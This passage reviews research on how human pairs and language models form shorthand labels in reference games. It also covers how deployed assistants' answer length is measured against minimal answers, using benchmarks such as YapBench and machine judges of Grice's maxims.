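Hawkins and colleagues found that speakers shortened their description of a tangram more after the listener had chosen correctly than after a mistake. The difference appeared when the same tangram returned a round later, but not on the next turn, when the target was a different figure. Speakers were therefore keeping track of which labels had worked. Boredom or practice alone would have led them to shorten their descriptions whether or not the listener understood.

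This analysis was exploratory, and the experimenters didn't control who made mistakes. Krauss and Weinheimer did vary the feedback in 1966. People who spoke into a tape recorder shortened their phrases less than people with a live listener, a difference that practice alone can't explain.

In the online game, speakers came to plan shorter messages even though listeners could not interrupt them, since each message arrived only once it was finished. The share of listeners who wrote at least one message also fell, from 75 per cent in the first round to 4 per cent in the last.

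Pairs can develop a shorthand without verbal feedback. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 49 pairs to build towers from domino-shaped blocks on a screen. An instructor typed directions, and a builder could respond only by placing blocks, which the instructor saw in real time. Over four rounds the instructions got shorter, while accuracy rose from 0.88 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect copy. Instructors who had begun with "one vertical, two horizontal, then one vertical again" later wrote "long C". References to single blocks fell from 7.3 to 3.6 per trial, and references to whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. A 100-character limit and a 30-second countdown on each turn gave instructors some reason to be brief, but both were the same in every round.

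### Least collaborative effort

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these results with their principle of least collaborative effort, which holds that partners minimise their combined effort. This includes all the work from the moment the speaker begins a reference until both accept that the listener has understood it. In older theories of least effort, the speaker looks for the shortest phrase that would make the reference clear. Under the collaborative principle, the speaker may say more or less than that if it saves the pair work overall.

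A speaker can do extra work to save the listener effort. For example, one speaker in the tangram game described a figure as the one "that doesn't look like anything" and immediately added that it was kind of like a tree. If the listener had needed to ask, the exchange would have taken a question and a pause as well as the same few words in reply. Speakers also corrected their own slips as soon as they noticed them, which kept misunderstandings from spreading into later turns.

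Listeners help by asking specific questions. A listener who hears "person putting a shoe on" could ask "What?", but by asking "Putting a shoe on?" the listener can show the speaker which part is unclear. Speakers sometimes offer a phrase they know is inadequate, because they are short of time or can't guess what the listener will accept. Fixing that phrase together can be quicker than composing a perfect description alone.

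The evidence for the principle is mostly qualitative. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs counted words, turns and types of phrase, but had no direct measure of mental effort, so they couldn't show that pairs minimized it. The unprompted additions and specific questions are the best evidence, because in those cases one partner does more work than necessary.

### When the partner or the pictures change

*Coordinating beliefs in conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) tested whether speakers would keep using their shortened descriptions of figures with a new partner. One pair went from 54 words on a figure to 11 by the third round and 4 by the sixth, after which the speakers changed partners. When the new partner had heard none of the earlier rounds, speakers went back to longer descriptions and then shortened them again over the next six rounds. This suggests that they had not simply learned a shorter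 name for each figure that they would use with anyone.

When two people settle on a term for something, they form what Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called a conceptual pact. In experiments they published in 1996, speakers first had to tell pictures of several shoes apart, so they used specific terms such as "pennyloafer". Later the pictures included only one shoe, and "shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept the specific term, especially if they had used it many times. They were more likely to switch to the simple word with a new partner. A pact can make people say more than the pictures require because changing a term that works may leave the listener wondering whether the speaker means something else.

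Charles Metzing and Susan Brennan found evidence of that confusion in 2003. Listeners were slower to find a familiar object when their original partner gave it a new name than when a new partner used that name. Researchers still disagree about how consistently speakers adapt to what a partner knows. William Horton and Boaz Keysar found in 1996 that speakers took account of shared information when they had time to plan, but not when they had to hurry.

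### How a pair's label spreads

These pacts raise a puzzle about ordinary words. If people start afresh with each partner, a community should never arrive at a common vocabulary. Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, propose that people keep beliefs at two levels: what words mean to people in general, and what they mean to each particular partner. A new partner starts out with the general expectations, and experience then adjusts both levels. In symbols,

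$$P(\Theta,\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K \mid D)\;\propto\; P(\Theta)\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(\theta_k\mid\Theta)\,P(D_k\mid\theta_k),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for the general meanings, $\theta_k$ for the meanings partner $k$ uses, and $D_k$ for the speaker's exchanges with that partner.

A speaker learns a lot about $\theta_k$ from one partner but only a little about $\Theta$. Suppose a speaker expects one stranger in four to accept "the angel" for a certain tangram, and holds this belief about as firmly as if it came from meeting four people. After $k$ partners have all accepted the label, the expected chance that the next stranger will accept it is $(1+k)/(4+k)$. That is 40 per cent after one partner, 57 after three and 73 after seven. Six successful rounds with one person leave it barely above 40, because they are all evidence about the same person.

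The account also explains why first descriptions are long. A speaker who doesn't know which words will work can include several in the hope that at least one does. As the uncertainty falls, the extra words add little, and the theory's cost per word, taken from the rational speech act model, favours dropping them.

Nicolas Fay and colleagues had seen this gradual spread in 2010, in groups of eight people who communicated by drawing. Each person played with the other seven in turn. After the first changes of partner, people went back to detailed drawings, but with later partners they started closer to the simple ones they had already settled on. Because there were only four groups, Hawkins and colleagues ran a larger experiment online, using words instead of drawings, and also found that people gradually carried their shorthand over to strangers.

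### Experts and novices in New York

Tangrams are equally unfamiliar to everyone, but real partners often differ in what they know. In 1987, Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark had pairs arrange postcards of New York landmarks. Some players knew the city and others didn't, and nobody told them whether their partner did. They worked it out almost immediately from the names and descriptions their partner used or failed to recognise.

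Two New Yorkers could rely on proper names. An expert paired with a newcomer had to describe what was visible on the card, such as a building's slanted top, but could also mention the name. The description already identified the card, so the name was redundant. But newcomers learned names this way and could use them in later rounds, which made the pair more efficient. A sentence that would be padding for an expert might therefore still teach a newcomer something useful.

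### Adjectives people don't need

Paul Engelhardt, Karl Bailey and Fernanda Ferreira found in 2006 that, even in simple tasks, speakers described objects in more detail than necessary almost a third of the time. Other participants rated these descriptions no worse than concise ones. But listeners' eye movements suggested that the extra detail briefly confused them. Readers and listeners may therefore approve of wording that slows them down.

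Judith Degen and colleagues argued in 2020 that some redundancy helps. Speakers often say "the small blue pin" when "the small pin" would do, but they seldom add a size when colour is enough. Degen and colleagues explain the difference by treating words as imperfect cues. People may disagree about what counts as small but rarely about what counts as blue, so an extra colour word helps more than an extra size word.

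For illustration, suppose "small" fits a small object with strength 0.8 and a big one with 0.2, while "blue" fits a blue object with 0.99 and a red one with 0.01. The target is a small blue pin, next to a big blue pin and a big red one. A listener who hears "small" picks the target with probability

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2+0.2}\approx 0.67.$$

Adding "blue" nearly rules out the red pin and raises the probability to 0.80. If the other two pins are instead a small red one and a big red one, "blue" alone gives 0.98, and adding "small" raises it only to 0.99. Under the 0.02-per-word penalty from the earlier tangram example, the redundant colour is worth including but the redundant size isn't.

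This explanation applies to redundancy that makes a target easier to identify. It doesn't justify repeating a point or keeping a 40-word description after the listener has understood a two-word label. It also doesn't establish whether speakers add colour words to help the listener, since colour is also easy to notice and mention.

People's word counts also vary with the set-up. The players studied by Hawkins, Frank and Goodman used fewer words overall than those in the 1986 game, probably because they typed instead of speaking. The researchers also caution that tangrams are distinctive objects that are easy to name. With scenes or events, people might keep more verbs and adjectives. A comparison between people and language models therefore needs to give both the same pictures, kind of partner and feedback.

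## Language models in the same reference games

Many language models now take in pictures as well as text, so researchers can use a model as the speaker, the listener, or both in a reference game. People who play these games learn to produce shorthand and to understand their partner's at the same time, but a model can have one skill without the other.

### Reading a shorthand and writing one

Hua and Artzi (2024) ran the first systematic test in *Talk Less, Interact Better*. They took 54 recorded games between people and replaced one player with a model. In each game, four similar photographs appeared six times each. They tested GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, Claude 3 Opus and two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA-1.5. Each model had the whole game so far in its context window.

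As a listener, GPT-4 received the human speakers' messages, which got shorter from round to round. It chose the right photograph 88.9 per cent of the time in the first round and 91.2 per cent in the last. When Hua and Artzi supplied each message without the history of the game, accuracy fell from 87.5 per cent in the first round to 83.8 in the last. The history therefore raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point at the start and 7 at the end, when the messages had turned into shorthand. GPT-4 and Claude reached 100 per cent in an easier version that showed the photographs only once and never changed their labels, but a model could succeed there by linking words to a label such as "Image B" without using the picture.

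Later studies of models as listeners have had mixed results. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, found that models' accuracy rose sharply over a game when they had the relevant earlier conversation, but stayed well below people's when they didn't. In *LVLMs are Bad at Overhearing Human Referential Communication* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), seven models followed conversations between two people who matched the same objects several times, and none improved consistently.

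To test models as speakers, Hua and Artzi used GPT-4 as the listener and wrote four sets of instructions, each more explicit than the one before:

1. The rules of the game only. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude produced longer messages in later rounds. IDEFICS and LLaVA mostly repeated their first message for each photograph.
2. Grice's maxim of quantity, with a request to consider how much information the listener still needs. Claude and GPT-4 shortened their messages, though GPT-4 did so far less than people do.
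3. An order to make the messages shorter and shorter. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude complied, and Claude got down to human length, but all three kept changing their wording.
4. An order to shorten and also to reuse words from earlier messages. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude then became both shorter and more consistent, much as people do.

The third result shows why length alone is a poor measure of shorthand. Hua and Artzi measured changes in wording with a word novelty rate, which counts the words a speaker has added or replaced since the last message about the same photograph and ignores dropped words. Shortening "brown dog asleep on the red sofa" to "dog on sofa" adds no novelty. Changing that to "sleepy terrier" saves another word, but both words are new, so the listener has to work out the reference again.

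### Adjusting to what the reader knows

In a counterpart to the postcard experiment with New Yorkers and newcomers, Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues (2025, *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*) asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 to describe photographs of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. The user claimed either to live and work in the city, or to live in an isolated region outside the United States and never to have been abroad. The table gives the average number of words in the descriptions.

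| Request | Reader | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the scene | Knows the city | 75 | 126 | 51 |
| Describe the scene | Stranger | 88 | 165 | 64 |
| Describe it so that I can remember and retell it | Knows the city | 94 | 202 | 61 |
| Describe it so that I can remember and retell it | Stranger | 110 | 244 | 79 |
| Describe it so that I can draw it | Knows the city | 159 | 284 | 120 |
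| Describe it so that I can draw it | Stranger | 161 | 295 | 123 |

In the first two tasks, all three models wrote more for strangers and used fewer proper names with them, as people do. The difference nearly disappeared when the user wanted to draw the scene, which requires every detail no matter who is asking.

Ryskin and colleagues worded the memory request to draw attention to the reader's limits. Someone who has to memorise and repeat a description has good reason to want a short one. The models adjusted the length of their descriptions to what the reader knew, but for readers who knew the city, they wrote 19 to 61 per cent more in response to the memory request than when the user simply asked for a description.

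Further experiments tested whether models shorten their descriptions over a conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo described the order of five pictures, then described it again after each of two reshuffles. When the user's messages got shorter from turn to turn, GPT-4-turbo's second answer was about 68 words shorter than its first. When the user's messages stayed roughly the same length, the drop was only 34 words. With sixteen pictures and messages of constant length, GPT-4o's second answer was 34 words longer than its first, and the length of GPT-4-turbo's hardly changed. Ryskin and colleagues conclude that the models mostly followed the length of the user's messages, a pattern they could have picked up in training, and had no tendency of their own to minimize effort.

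That conclusion needs some caution, partly because the longer messages were also requests for more information. In the shrinking version, the second message was "How are they arranged this time?", while in the constant-length version it was a request to explain how the new arrangement compared with the first. The paper also prints identical estimates for the five-picture and sixteen-picture versions with shrinking messages, so the size of the sixteen-picture contrast is uncertain. No listener had to pick anything out, so the models never got evidence that a shorter answer would have worked.

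### Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs

In a full game, the listener's choices supply that evidence. The GPT-5 pairs studied by Jones and colleagues learned a great deal from it, while their descriptions went from 58 words to 56. The researchers ran the model in October 2025 and analysed games by 109 people, who played either with each other or with GPT-5. Partners swapped roles every turn, the speaker sent a single message, and both players saw the correct figure after each choice.

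Human pairs' accuracy rose from 81 per cent in the first round to 93 in the fifth. GPT-5 pairs began at 56 per cent, jumped to 86 in the second round and reached 99 by the fourth. The two copies of the model often misunderstood each other's descriptions at first, so they must have used the feedback to improve. Mixed pairs started at 54 per cent and reached only about 70 in the last round, with messages of around 30 words.

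Several things went wrong when people played with GPT-5. Pure analogies, such as "the ice skater", made up 68 per cent of descriptions in human pairs but only 5 per cent in GPT-5 pairs, where nearly all the rest listed shapes and positions, alone or alongside an analogy. People who played with GPT-5 often offered a short label that the model did not adopt, and they wrote longer messages to it than to other people. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, the success of a description had no detectable effect on how closely the next one resembled it. In every other combination of speaker and listener, a description resembled the previous one more closely if that one had succeeded.

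In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result from pairs of a newer model, GPT-5.2. They used photographs of twelve baskets, which lack obvious names and are easy to confuse. The same player described the baskets in order in all four rounds while the other arranged them, and both could write as much as they liked. Human pairs' accuracy rose from 80 per cent to above 90, while that of GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92 per cent to 77.

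The GPT-5.2 pairs wrote 1,355 words in the first round and 1,384 in the last, or about 115 words per basket counting both partners. Human pairs began with about a third as many words and cut roughly 75 in each later round. Much of the models' text was confirmation, with the listening copy repeating the whole description back and often asking whether it had the right basket. This was partly because the speaker was instructed to encourage confirmation. It was also instructed to be concise and favour short turns, but that had no visible effect.

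Mixed pairs did badly here too. With GPT-5.2 as the speaker and a person as the listener, accuracy began at 85 per cent and dropped by about 15 percentage points a round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it kept adding new details to descriptions that had already worked. When asked whether the collaboration had improved over the rounds, these listeners gave an average rating of 2.1 out of 5, compared with 4.9 from listeners paired with a human speaker.

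Older models showed the same style. *Measuring How (Not Just Whether) VLMs Build Common Ground* (Imai, İnan and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which two players each see three photographs and have to work out which ones they share. Each model played 50 three-round games with a copy of itself.

| Players | Score out of 18 | Words per game | Turns per game | Words per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
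| People | 16.6 | 338 | 74 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 800 | 15 | 55 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.5 | 428 | 23 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 12.6 | 806 | 15 | 52 |

People described each picture a little at a time and added more only if their partner's reply showed it was needed. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku described each picture at length before getting a reply, so much of what they wrote was bound to be unnecessary. Even GPT-4.1's respectable score overstates how well the copies understood each other. GPT-4.1 pairs scored 1.1 points more out of 6 in rounds where both players had the same correct answers, because one copy could adopt the guesses that the other had revealed. For people, the difference was less than a tenth of a point.

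### The same words without a shared history

When two partners use the same words for a figure, they may have agreed on a label, or they may just be using the words that anyone would choose for that shape. The second possibility is a serious one for two copies of the same model. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, separated the two with a matched-pair control. They ran 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies (the version of August 2025) on a tangram game and compared them with 42 pairs of people from an existing collection of spoken dialogues. The control has three steps:

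1. Take a round in which one pair described a particular piece.
2. Find a round in which a different pair described the same piece at about the same point in its session, if possible with a similar number of turns and the same outcome.
3. Join the two rounds as if the players had been partners, and measure how often their turns contain shared wording.

The players in such an artificial pair have equal experience of the piece but have not played together. If partners build up a private vocabulary, real pairs should share more wording than artificial ones. Among people, about one turn in five contained shared wording in real pairs, and the odds were nearly seven times higher than in artificial pairs. Among GPT-5 copies, 97.9% of turns contained shared wording in real pairs and 98.2% in artificial ones.

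The human speakers used 29 words at the first mention of a piece and 15 at the second, a cut of 47 per cent. GPT-5 went from 72 to 69, a cut of under 4 per cent. It still got 95 per cent of its rounds right, but it failed more often as the session went on, when a shared history should have helped most.

The 0.979 and 0.982 look decisive, but they sit so close to the maximum that they could hide a real difference. A turn counts as shared if it contains at least one common phrase, and GPT-5's turns averaged 59 tokens against about 7 for people. Suppose each word has a probability $q$ of belonging to a common phrase. A turn of $n$ words then counts as shared with probability

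$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 3 per cent, this gives 19 per cent for a 7-word turn and 83 per cent for a 59-word one, although the rate per word is the same. At GPT-5's length, if a shared history doubled $q$ from 6.5 to 13 per cent, the measure would rise only from 98 per cent to nearly 100. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that long turns push the measure to its maximum. They also counted how much shared wording each round contained, and the real GPT-5 pairs had modestly more than the artificial ones in the middle of the session. They conclude that shared history added only marginally to the shared wording that the model's general habits already produced.

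The sessions were also short because the software ended each one as soon as a copy revealed the tag that identified the target, which eventually happened to all 45 pairs. Each piece came up only 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The short sessions can't explain the difference in length, which is clear by the second mention, but GPT-5 had few chances to settle on a label.

### Why the studies disagree

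Jones and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 pairs form shared shorthand, usually called conventions in this literature. But Zeng and colleagues found no trace of common ground in GPT-5.2, and Wang and colleagues found coordination without conceptual pacts. Results were poorer still in Zhao and Conwell's *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game* (2025), where model pairs got only 10 to 30 per cent of the figures right over six rounds, with little improvement, while people went from 78 to 96 per cent. According to *TRACE* (2026), a later study of the same tangrams, the models were GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

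| Study and model | Set-up | Length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 | Tangrams, roles swap every turn, one message, right answer shown each time | 58 to 56 words per description | 56 to 99% |
| Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 | Tangrams, roles swap after a correct guess, free talk, told whether each guess is right | 72 to 69 words per description | 95% overall, falling |
| Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.2 | Baskets, fixed roles, free talk, feedback after each round of twelve | 1,355 to 1,384 words per round | 92 to 77% |

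The studies consistently find that these models hardly shorten their descriptions on their own. The studies differ in their findings on accuracy and in what they count as a convention.

Some of the difference in accuracy comes from the tasks. Jones and colleagues asked for one figure at a time and showed the answer immediately, so a pair received 50 corrections. In Zeng and colleagues' task, players had to keep twelve baskets in order and saw how they had done only after a whole round. When GPT-5.2 lost its place and described the wrong basket, accuracy fell even if the description was good. Fixed roles may also matter, since a copy that both sends and receives descriptions sees which wording works from both sides. Nobody has varied the roles while keeping everything else the same.

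The level of reasoning is another possible explanation. Zeng and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's reasoning to keep its replies fast, whereas Jones and colleagues used a low level and Wang and colleagues a high one. In follow-up runs with low reasoning, GPT-5.2 pairs scored 100, 92, 100 and 92 per cent over the four rounds, so accuracy no longer declined steadily. They still used 1,232 words in the first round and 1,134 in the last. Each follow-up consisted of only one or two sessions, too few for firm conclusions about accuracy, but word counts barely changed in any of them. Pairing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 didn't produce a shorthand either. The wordiest combination, with Opus 4.5 as the speaker, used nearly 2,700 words in its first round.

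The prompts also differed. In the basket game, the copies' prompt included the line "Previous round feedback shows DIFFERENT baskets", although the same twelve baskets returned in a new order. A model that took that line literally had less reason to reuse a label.

Two studies measured shared wording differently. Jones and colleagues divided the number of words that two successive descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both. Zeng and colleagues divided the number of shared content words by the length of the newer description. Suppose a person cuts a description from 20 words to 6, all from the original, while a model writes 56 words each time and carries over 42 of them. If every word is a content word and no description repeats a word, the first measure is higher for the model (0.6 versus 0.3), while the second is higher for the person (1 versus 0.75).

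| Measure | Person: 20 words to 6 | Model: 56 words to 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Common words ÷ all different words | 6/20 = 0.30 | 42/70 = 0.60 |
| Common words ÷ newer description | 6/6 = 1.00 | 42/56 = 0.75 |

The model looks twice as consistent as the person by the first measure, but less consistent by the second. Shortening a description is enough to lower the first measure, so the high overlap of GPT-5 pairs in the tangram game is partly due to their descriptions staying long.

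Only Wang and colleagues used a control for shared history. Jones and colleagues infer a shared history from the rise in accuracy, since two copies that already spoke the same private language would have been accurate from the start. Both findings can be true, because GPT-5 pairs can learn which features of a figure the other copy will recognise and still end up with a description that any third copy would use and understand.

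### How much the missing cost explains

Like Jones and colleagues, Hua and Artzi point to the missing cost. They argue that models don't perceive the effort of communicating and so have no inherent reason to reduce it. Imai and colleagues also call extra tokens "virtually costless" for a model, but they list two other causes: training texts contain millions of captions for single pictures and very few long collaborative dialogues, and post-training rewards agreeable, helpful-sounding answers. None of the experiments so far varied the cost of a token, but they do test some implications of the missing-cost explanation.

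If models are verbose because their words have no cost, they should be able to shorten their descriptions when given a reason to. GPT-4 did so under Hua and Artzi's most explicit instructions in 2024, as did GPT-5.5, the newest speaker in these experiments, in *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026). GPT-5.5 remained accurate but kept its full descriptions when told to be informative but concise. When told outright to shorten and reuse expressions, it settled on labels of two or three words, such as "rect picnic" and "bunny red eye", and accuracy stayed high. The few less accurate sessions involved labels like "dark round basket", which could fit several baskets in a crowded set.

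A general request for brevity is thus much less effective than an instruction that spells out the behaviour. Imai and colleagues came closest to giving words a cost, with a revised prompt that told GPT-4.1 that shorter dialogues and fewer turns would earn higher scores. Its word count then fell from round to round, though less steeply than people's. The prompt also made several other changes, including a ban on revealing guesses, so the drop can't be attributed to the promised score alone. These results show that models can shorten their messages but don't tend to do so on their own. A missing cost of words would produce that pattern, but so would any training that made long answers the default.

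Error rates sharpen the earlier argument from combined effort, in which the best length is proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ and $K$ reflects the risk of misunderstanding. In the tangram game, the error rate of GPT-5 pairs fell from 44 per cent to 1 per cent while length stayed almost constant. That is a 44-fold fall in $K$, which should have reduced the best length by a factor of about 6.6, from 58 words to about 9, for any writer who gave the reader's time some weight.

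But the reader in those games was another copy of GPT-5, which processes a 56-word message in one pass, so a long message takes up no person's time. Two copies gain almost nothing from shorthand, and their failure to develop it is weak evidence of how the model treats people. The mixed pairs are a better test. With a person listening, GPT-5.2 shortened its basket descriptions by about three content words per basket each round, mostly in the second round. With another copy listening, it did not clearly shorten them. It may have been following the short replies of its human partners, who typically wrote "done" or "got it", much as GPT-4-turbo seemed to follow the length of the user's messages.

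Apart from the missing cost of words, a tendency to repeat earlier text can also keep a model's messages long. Hua and Artzi measured the probability that IDEFICS and LLaVA assigned to whole transcripts of 54 human games, and to altered versions in which the speaker repeated the first-round message every time. Both models assigned the repetitive version a higher probability in all 54 cases. A program that predicts text tends to continue the patterns in it, and a long description that has already appeared twice is a strong pattern. Access restrictions prevented the same test on GPT-4, Gemini and Claude, so it's unknown whether this tendency is as strong in better models.

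Jones and colleagues tested the link between length and understanding in a second experiment with 142 people. They wrote a "humanlike" prompt that told GPT-5 to use analogies, keep descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They adjusted the prompt on pairs of copies of the model until description lengths followed the same curve as people's. A description might begin as "leaping dancer" plus a list of body parts and end as just "leaping dancer".

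When paired with people, GPT-5 with this prompt wrote messages no longer than those in human pairs and used analogies about as often as people did. Its partners thought it was human 59 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent with the ordinary prompt. Accuracy was slightly higher than with the ordinary prompt, but accuracy and shared wording both remained clearly below those of human pairs, so length was not the main obstacle between people and GPT-5. Jones and colleagues suspect that people and GPT-5 interpret the figures differently, so a label that seems obvious to one doesn't help the other. Pairs of GPT-5 copies with the same prompt wrote short messages and were accurate and consistent, which fits that idea, although this part of the work was not pre-registered.

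Wang and colleagues make a related argument from their control, which compares real pairs with artificial ones. They accept that GPT-5's descriptions plausibly stayed long because the game didn't penalize extra words. But a wordy speaker can still pick up a partner's particular expressions, so the lack of a penalty shouldn't erase the difference between real and artificial pairs. On this view, it doesn't explain why GPT-5's descriptions lacked partner-specific labels.

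Shortening a description may be hard to separate from forming a partner-specific label, because such a label is largely what remains after a pair has cut a description down. A partner needs shared history to understand "the angel", since a stranger might have said "the ghost", while a description that lists every corner and colour works for anyone. A speaker who never has to cut may never need a phrase that only one partner would understand. GPT-5 copies also start out far more alike than two people do, so they would tend to reach the same label with any partner. Applying the matched-pair control to copies that shorten on instruction, like those in the second tangram experiment or the GPT-5.5 sessions, could settle some of this. If short labels still matched across artificial pairs, the likeness of the copies would be the better explanation, but if they matched only within real pairs, the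 missing cost of words would explain more than Wang and colleagues allow.

None of these experiments with speakers covers a model from the second half of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, so it is unknown whether the latest models shorten their messages without being told to. Prompts are also an indirect test, because they describe a preference for brevity without penalizing the model for each token. Training can add that penalty. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained this way develop a shorthand with people, provided that the reward also depends on being understood.

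## Measurements of length in deployed assistants

Reference games test whether a model shortens its messages as it builds up a history with a partner. Many people ask an assistant for one fact or one command and then leave, so no such history builds up. The relevant measure in those cases is how much longer the first answer is than it needs to be.

### Counting the characters beyond a minimal answer

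In January 2026, Borisov and colleagues published YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts for which a short answer is enough. They wrote a minimal answer to each and ran the prompts on 76 models, counting some models twice, with and without reasoning. The prompts fall into three groups:

- 60 unclear messages, such as "42", "help" or a row of punctuation marks, where the minimal answer is a short request for clarification or an acknowledgement
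- 126 factual questions, such as the capital of Australia
- 118 requests for a single command or line of code

The score for a prompt is the number of characters beyond the minimal answer. If the model's reply has $L$ characters and the minimal answer has $B$, then

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; L - B).$$

For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." has 25, an excess of 12. Adding "It was published in 1949." raises the excess to 38. The reply "Orwell" is shorter than the minimal answer and scores zero.

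Each prompt starts a new conversation with no other instructions. Borisov and colleagues count only the visible answer and ignore formatting marks. A model's overall index is the average of its median excesses in the three groups. The table shows some of the results, and its last row gives the median of all 76 models for each column.

| Model | Unclear messages | Facts | Commands | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
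| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 218 | 51 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 335 | 87 | 257 | 226 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 284 | 130 | 442 | 285 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 235 | 303 | 741 | 426 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,200 | 986 | 2,096 | 1,427 |
| Middle of all 76 | 190 | 127 | 461 | 274 |

An excess of 274 characters is roughly 46 words, at about six characters per word including the space. A person would need about 12 seconds to read them and almost a minute to type them.

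The models are wordy on different kinds of prompts. GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer requests for facts and commands almost as briefly as possible, but they write a good deal when the message is unclear. GPT-4o is about as brief as GPT-5.2 on facts, but it adds little when the message is unclear and a lot when asked for a command. Asked for the Git command that shows the state of a project's files, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the two-word command, then explained its output, printed an example and listed several variants. Gemini 3 Flash responded to the bare number "42" with facts about molybdenum, rainbows, baseball and Spider-Man.

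Writing a word takes no effort for any model in the table, yet their scores differ by a factor of 63. The absence of that effort may help explain why every model goes beyond the minimum, but it can't explain the differences between them. GLM-4.5 had an index of 1,427 (±487), while its successor from the same developer, GLM-4.7, had an index of 66 (±41). The drop is large even allowing for these wide margins of error. Differences in training are the most likely cause.

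Newer models aren't reliably briefer. Among the 57 models with a known release date, the index rose slightly with date (correlation 0.21), which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, has the lowest index. Reasoning had no consistent effect either. It halved DeepSeek V3.2's index, from 426 to 215, tripled Qwen-Plus's, from 267 to 800, and left GPT-5.2's almost unchanged. The published results only cover models up to late 2025, so they don't include Claude Fable 5.2, but Borisov and colleagues maintain a live leaderboard for later models.

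A model can get a low score on YapBench even if it generates a lot of text. When the open model Olmo 3.1 received the message "1", it generated several hundred words of reasoning before it replied "How can I help you? Ask me anything!" YapBench counts only the eight words of the reply, which is the right measure of what the user has to read but leaves out most of the tokens that someone has to pay for.

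The medians also don't reflect occasional very long answers. A model that answered 60 of the 118 command prompts with no excess and added 1,000 characters to each of the other 58 would have a median excess of zero and an average excess of 492 characters.

### Whether a minimal answer is the right yardstick

Borisov and colleagues define a minimal answer as the shortest one that is still correct, clear and sufficient for a typical user. They settled the wording by internal review and dropped prompts on which the reviewers kept disagreeing. Comparing responses with a minimal answer makes the score easy to interpret and separates needless length from length the question requires. But the standard is strict, because even a complete sentence counts as excess. Few readers would call "Paris is the capital of France." verbose, though it is 26 characters longer than "Paris".

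If a plain sentence were the standard for facts, the middle model's excess would fall from 127 characters to about 100, or 17 words. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 would have an excess of around 25 characters, which would hardly burden a reader. The choice of standard therefore matters much more for models near the top of the ranking than for those near the bottom.

Extra text can also save the user a follow-up question. Under the rough reading-time calculation from the first section, the middle model's additions save time on factual questions if at least 24 per cent of users would otherwise have asked for them. For commands, the figure is 53 per cent. It seems unlikely that half of all users want a command explained, though a beginner may well. But the calculation assumes that people read everything. If the answer comes first, a reader can ignore the rest, so the position of the extra text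 matters as well as its length, and YapBench does not measure position.

The benchmark also doesn't check whether answers are correct, because Borisov and colleagues chose questions that nearly any model can answer. If asked for the capital of Australia, a model that wrongly answered "Sydney" would get a perfect score, because "Sydney" is shorter than "Canberra". Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks that need detail, so that a model can't do well just by always being terse. For now, the benchmark measures excess length on easy, isolated requests and can't show whether a model is too brief on hard ones.

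### Machine judges of quantity

Most questions have no agreed minimal answer. Someone who asks strangers online how to handle a family quarrel might need a paragraph or a page. In *Not What, But How*, Pawar, Masud and colleagues (2026) studied answers to such questions. They collected about 376,000 posts from 57 Reddit communities covering seven countries and had three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters answer each one. One of those models, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether each of the 1.1 million answers followed each of Grice's four maxims.

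Pawar and colleagues report that the answers generally seemed genuine and reliable but tended to be wordy. Gemma 3 12B followed the maxims best overall. The models' ranking on quantity and manner, the two maxims that govern length, varied by country and topic. This suggests that how well a model judges length depends partly on the question, as YapBench also found with much simpler prompts.

A machine judge can grade a million open-ended answers, which no group of human readers could realistically do. But it grades quantity only as pass or fail. An answer fails if it includes unnecessary detail or leaves out something necessary, so the failure rate alone can't show that answers are too long. An answer with one unnecessary sentence also gets the same grade as an answer with ten unnecessary paragraphs.

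The judge also makes mistakes. Two people checked 150 of its verdicts on quantity, and one agreed with 71 per cent of them and the other with 82. They were asked whether a given label was correct, which may have made them more inclined to agree than if they had judged the answers afresh. Suppose the judge is right with probability $a$, whether or not the answer breaks the maxim. If the true share of violations is $v$, the judge will report

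$$(1-a) + (2a-1)\,v.$$

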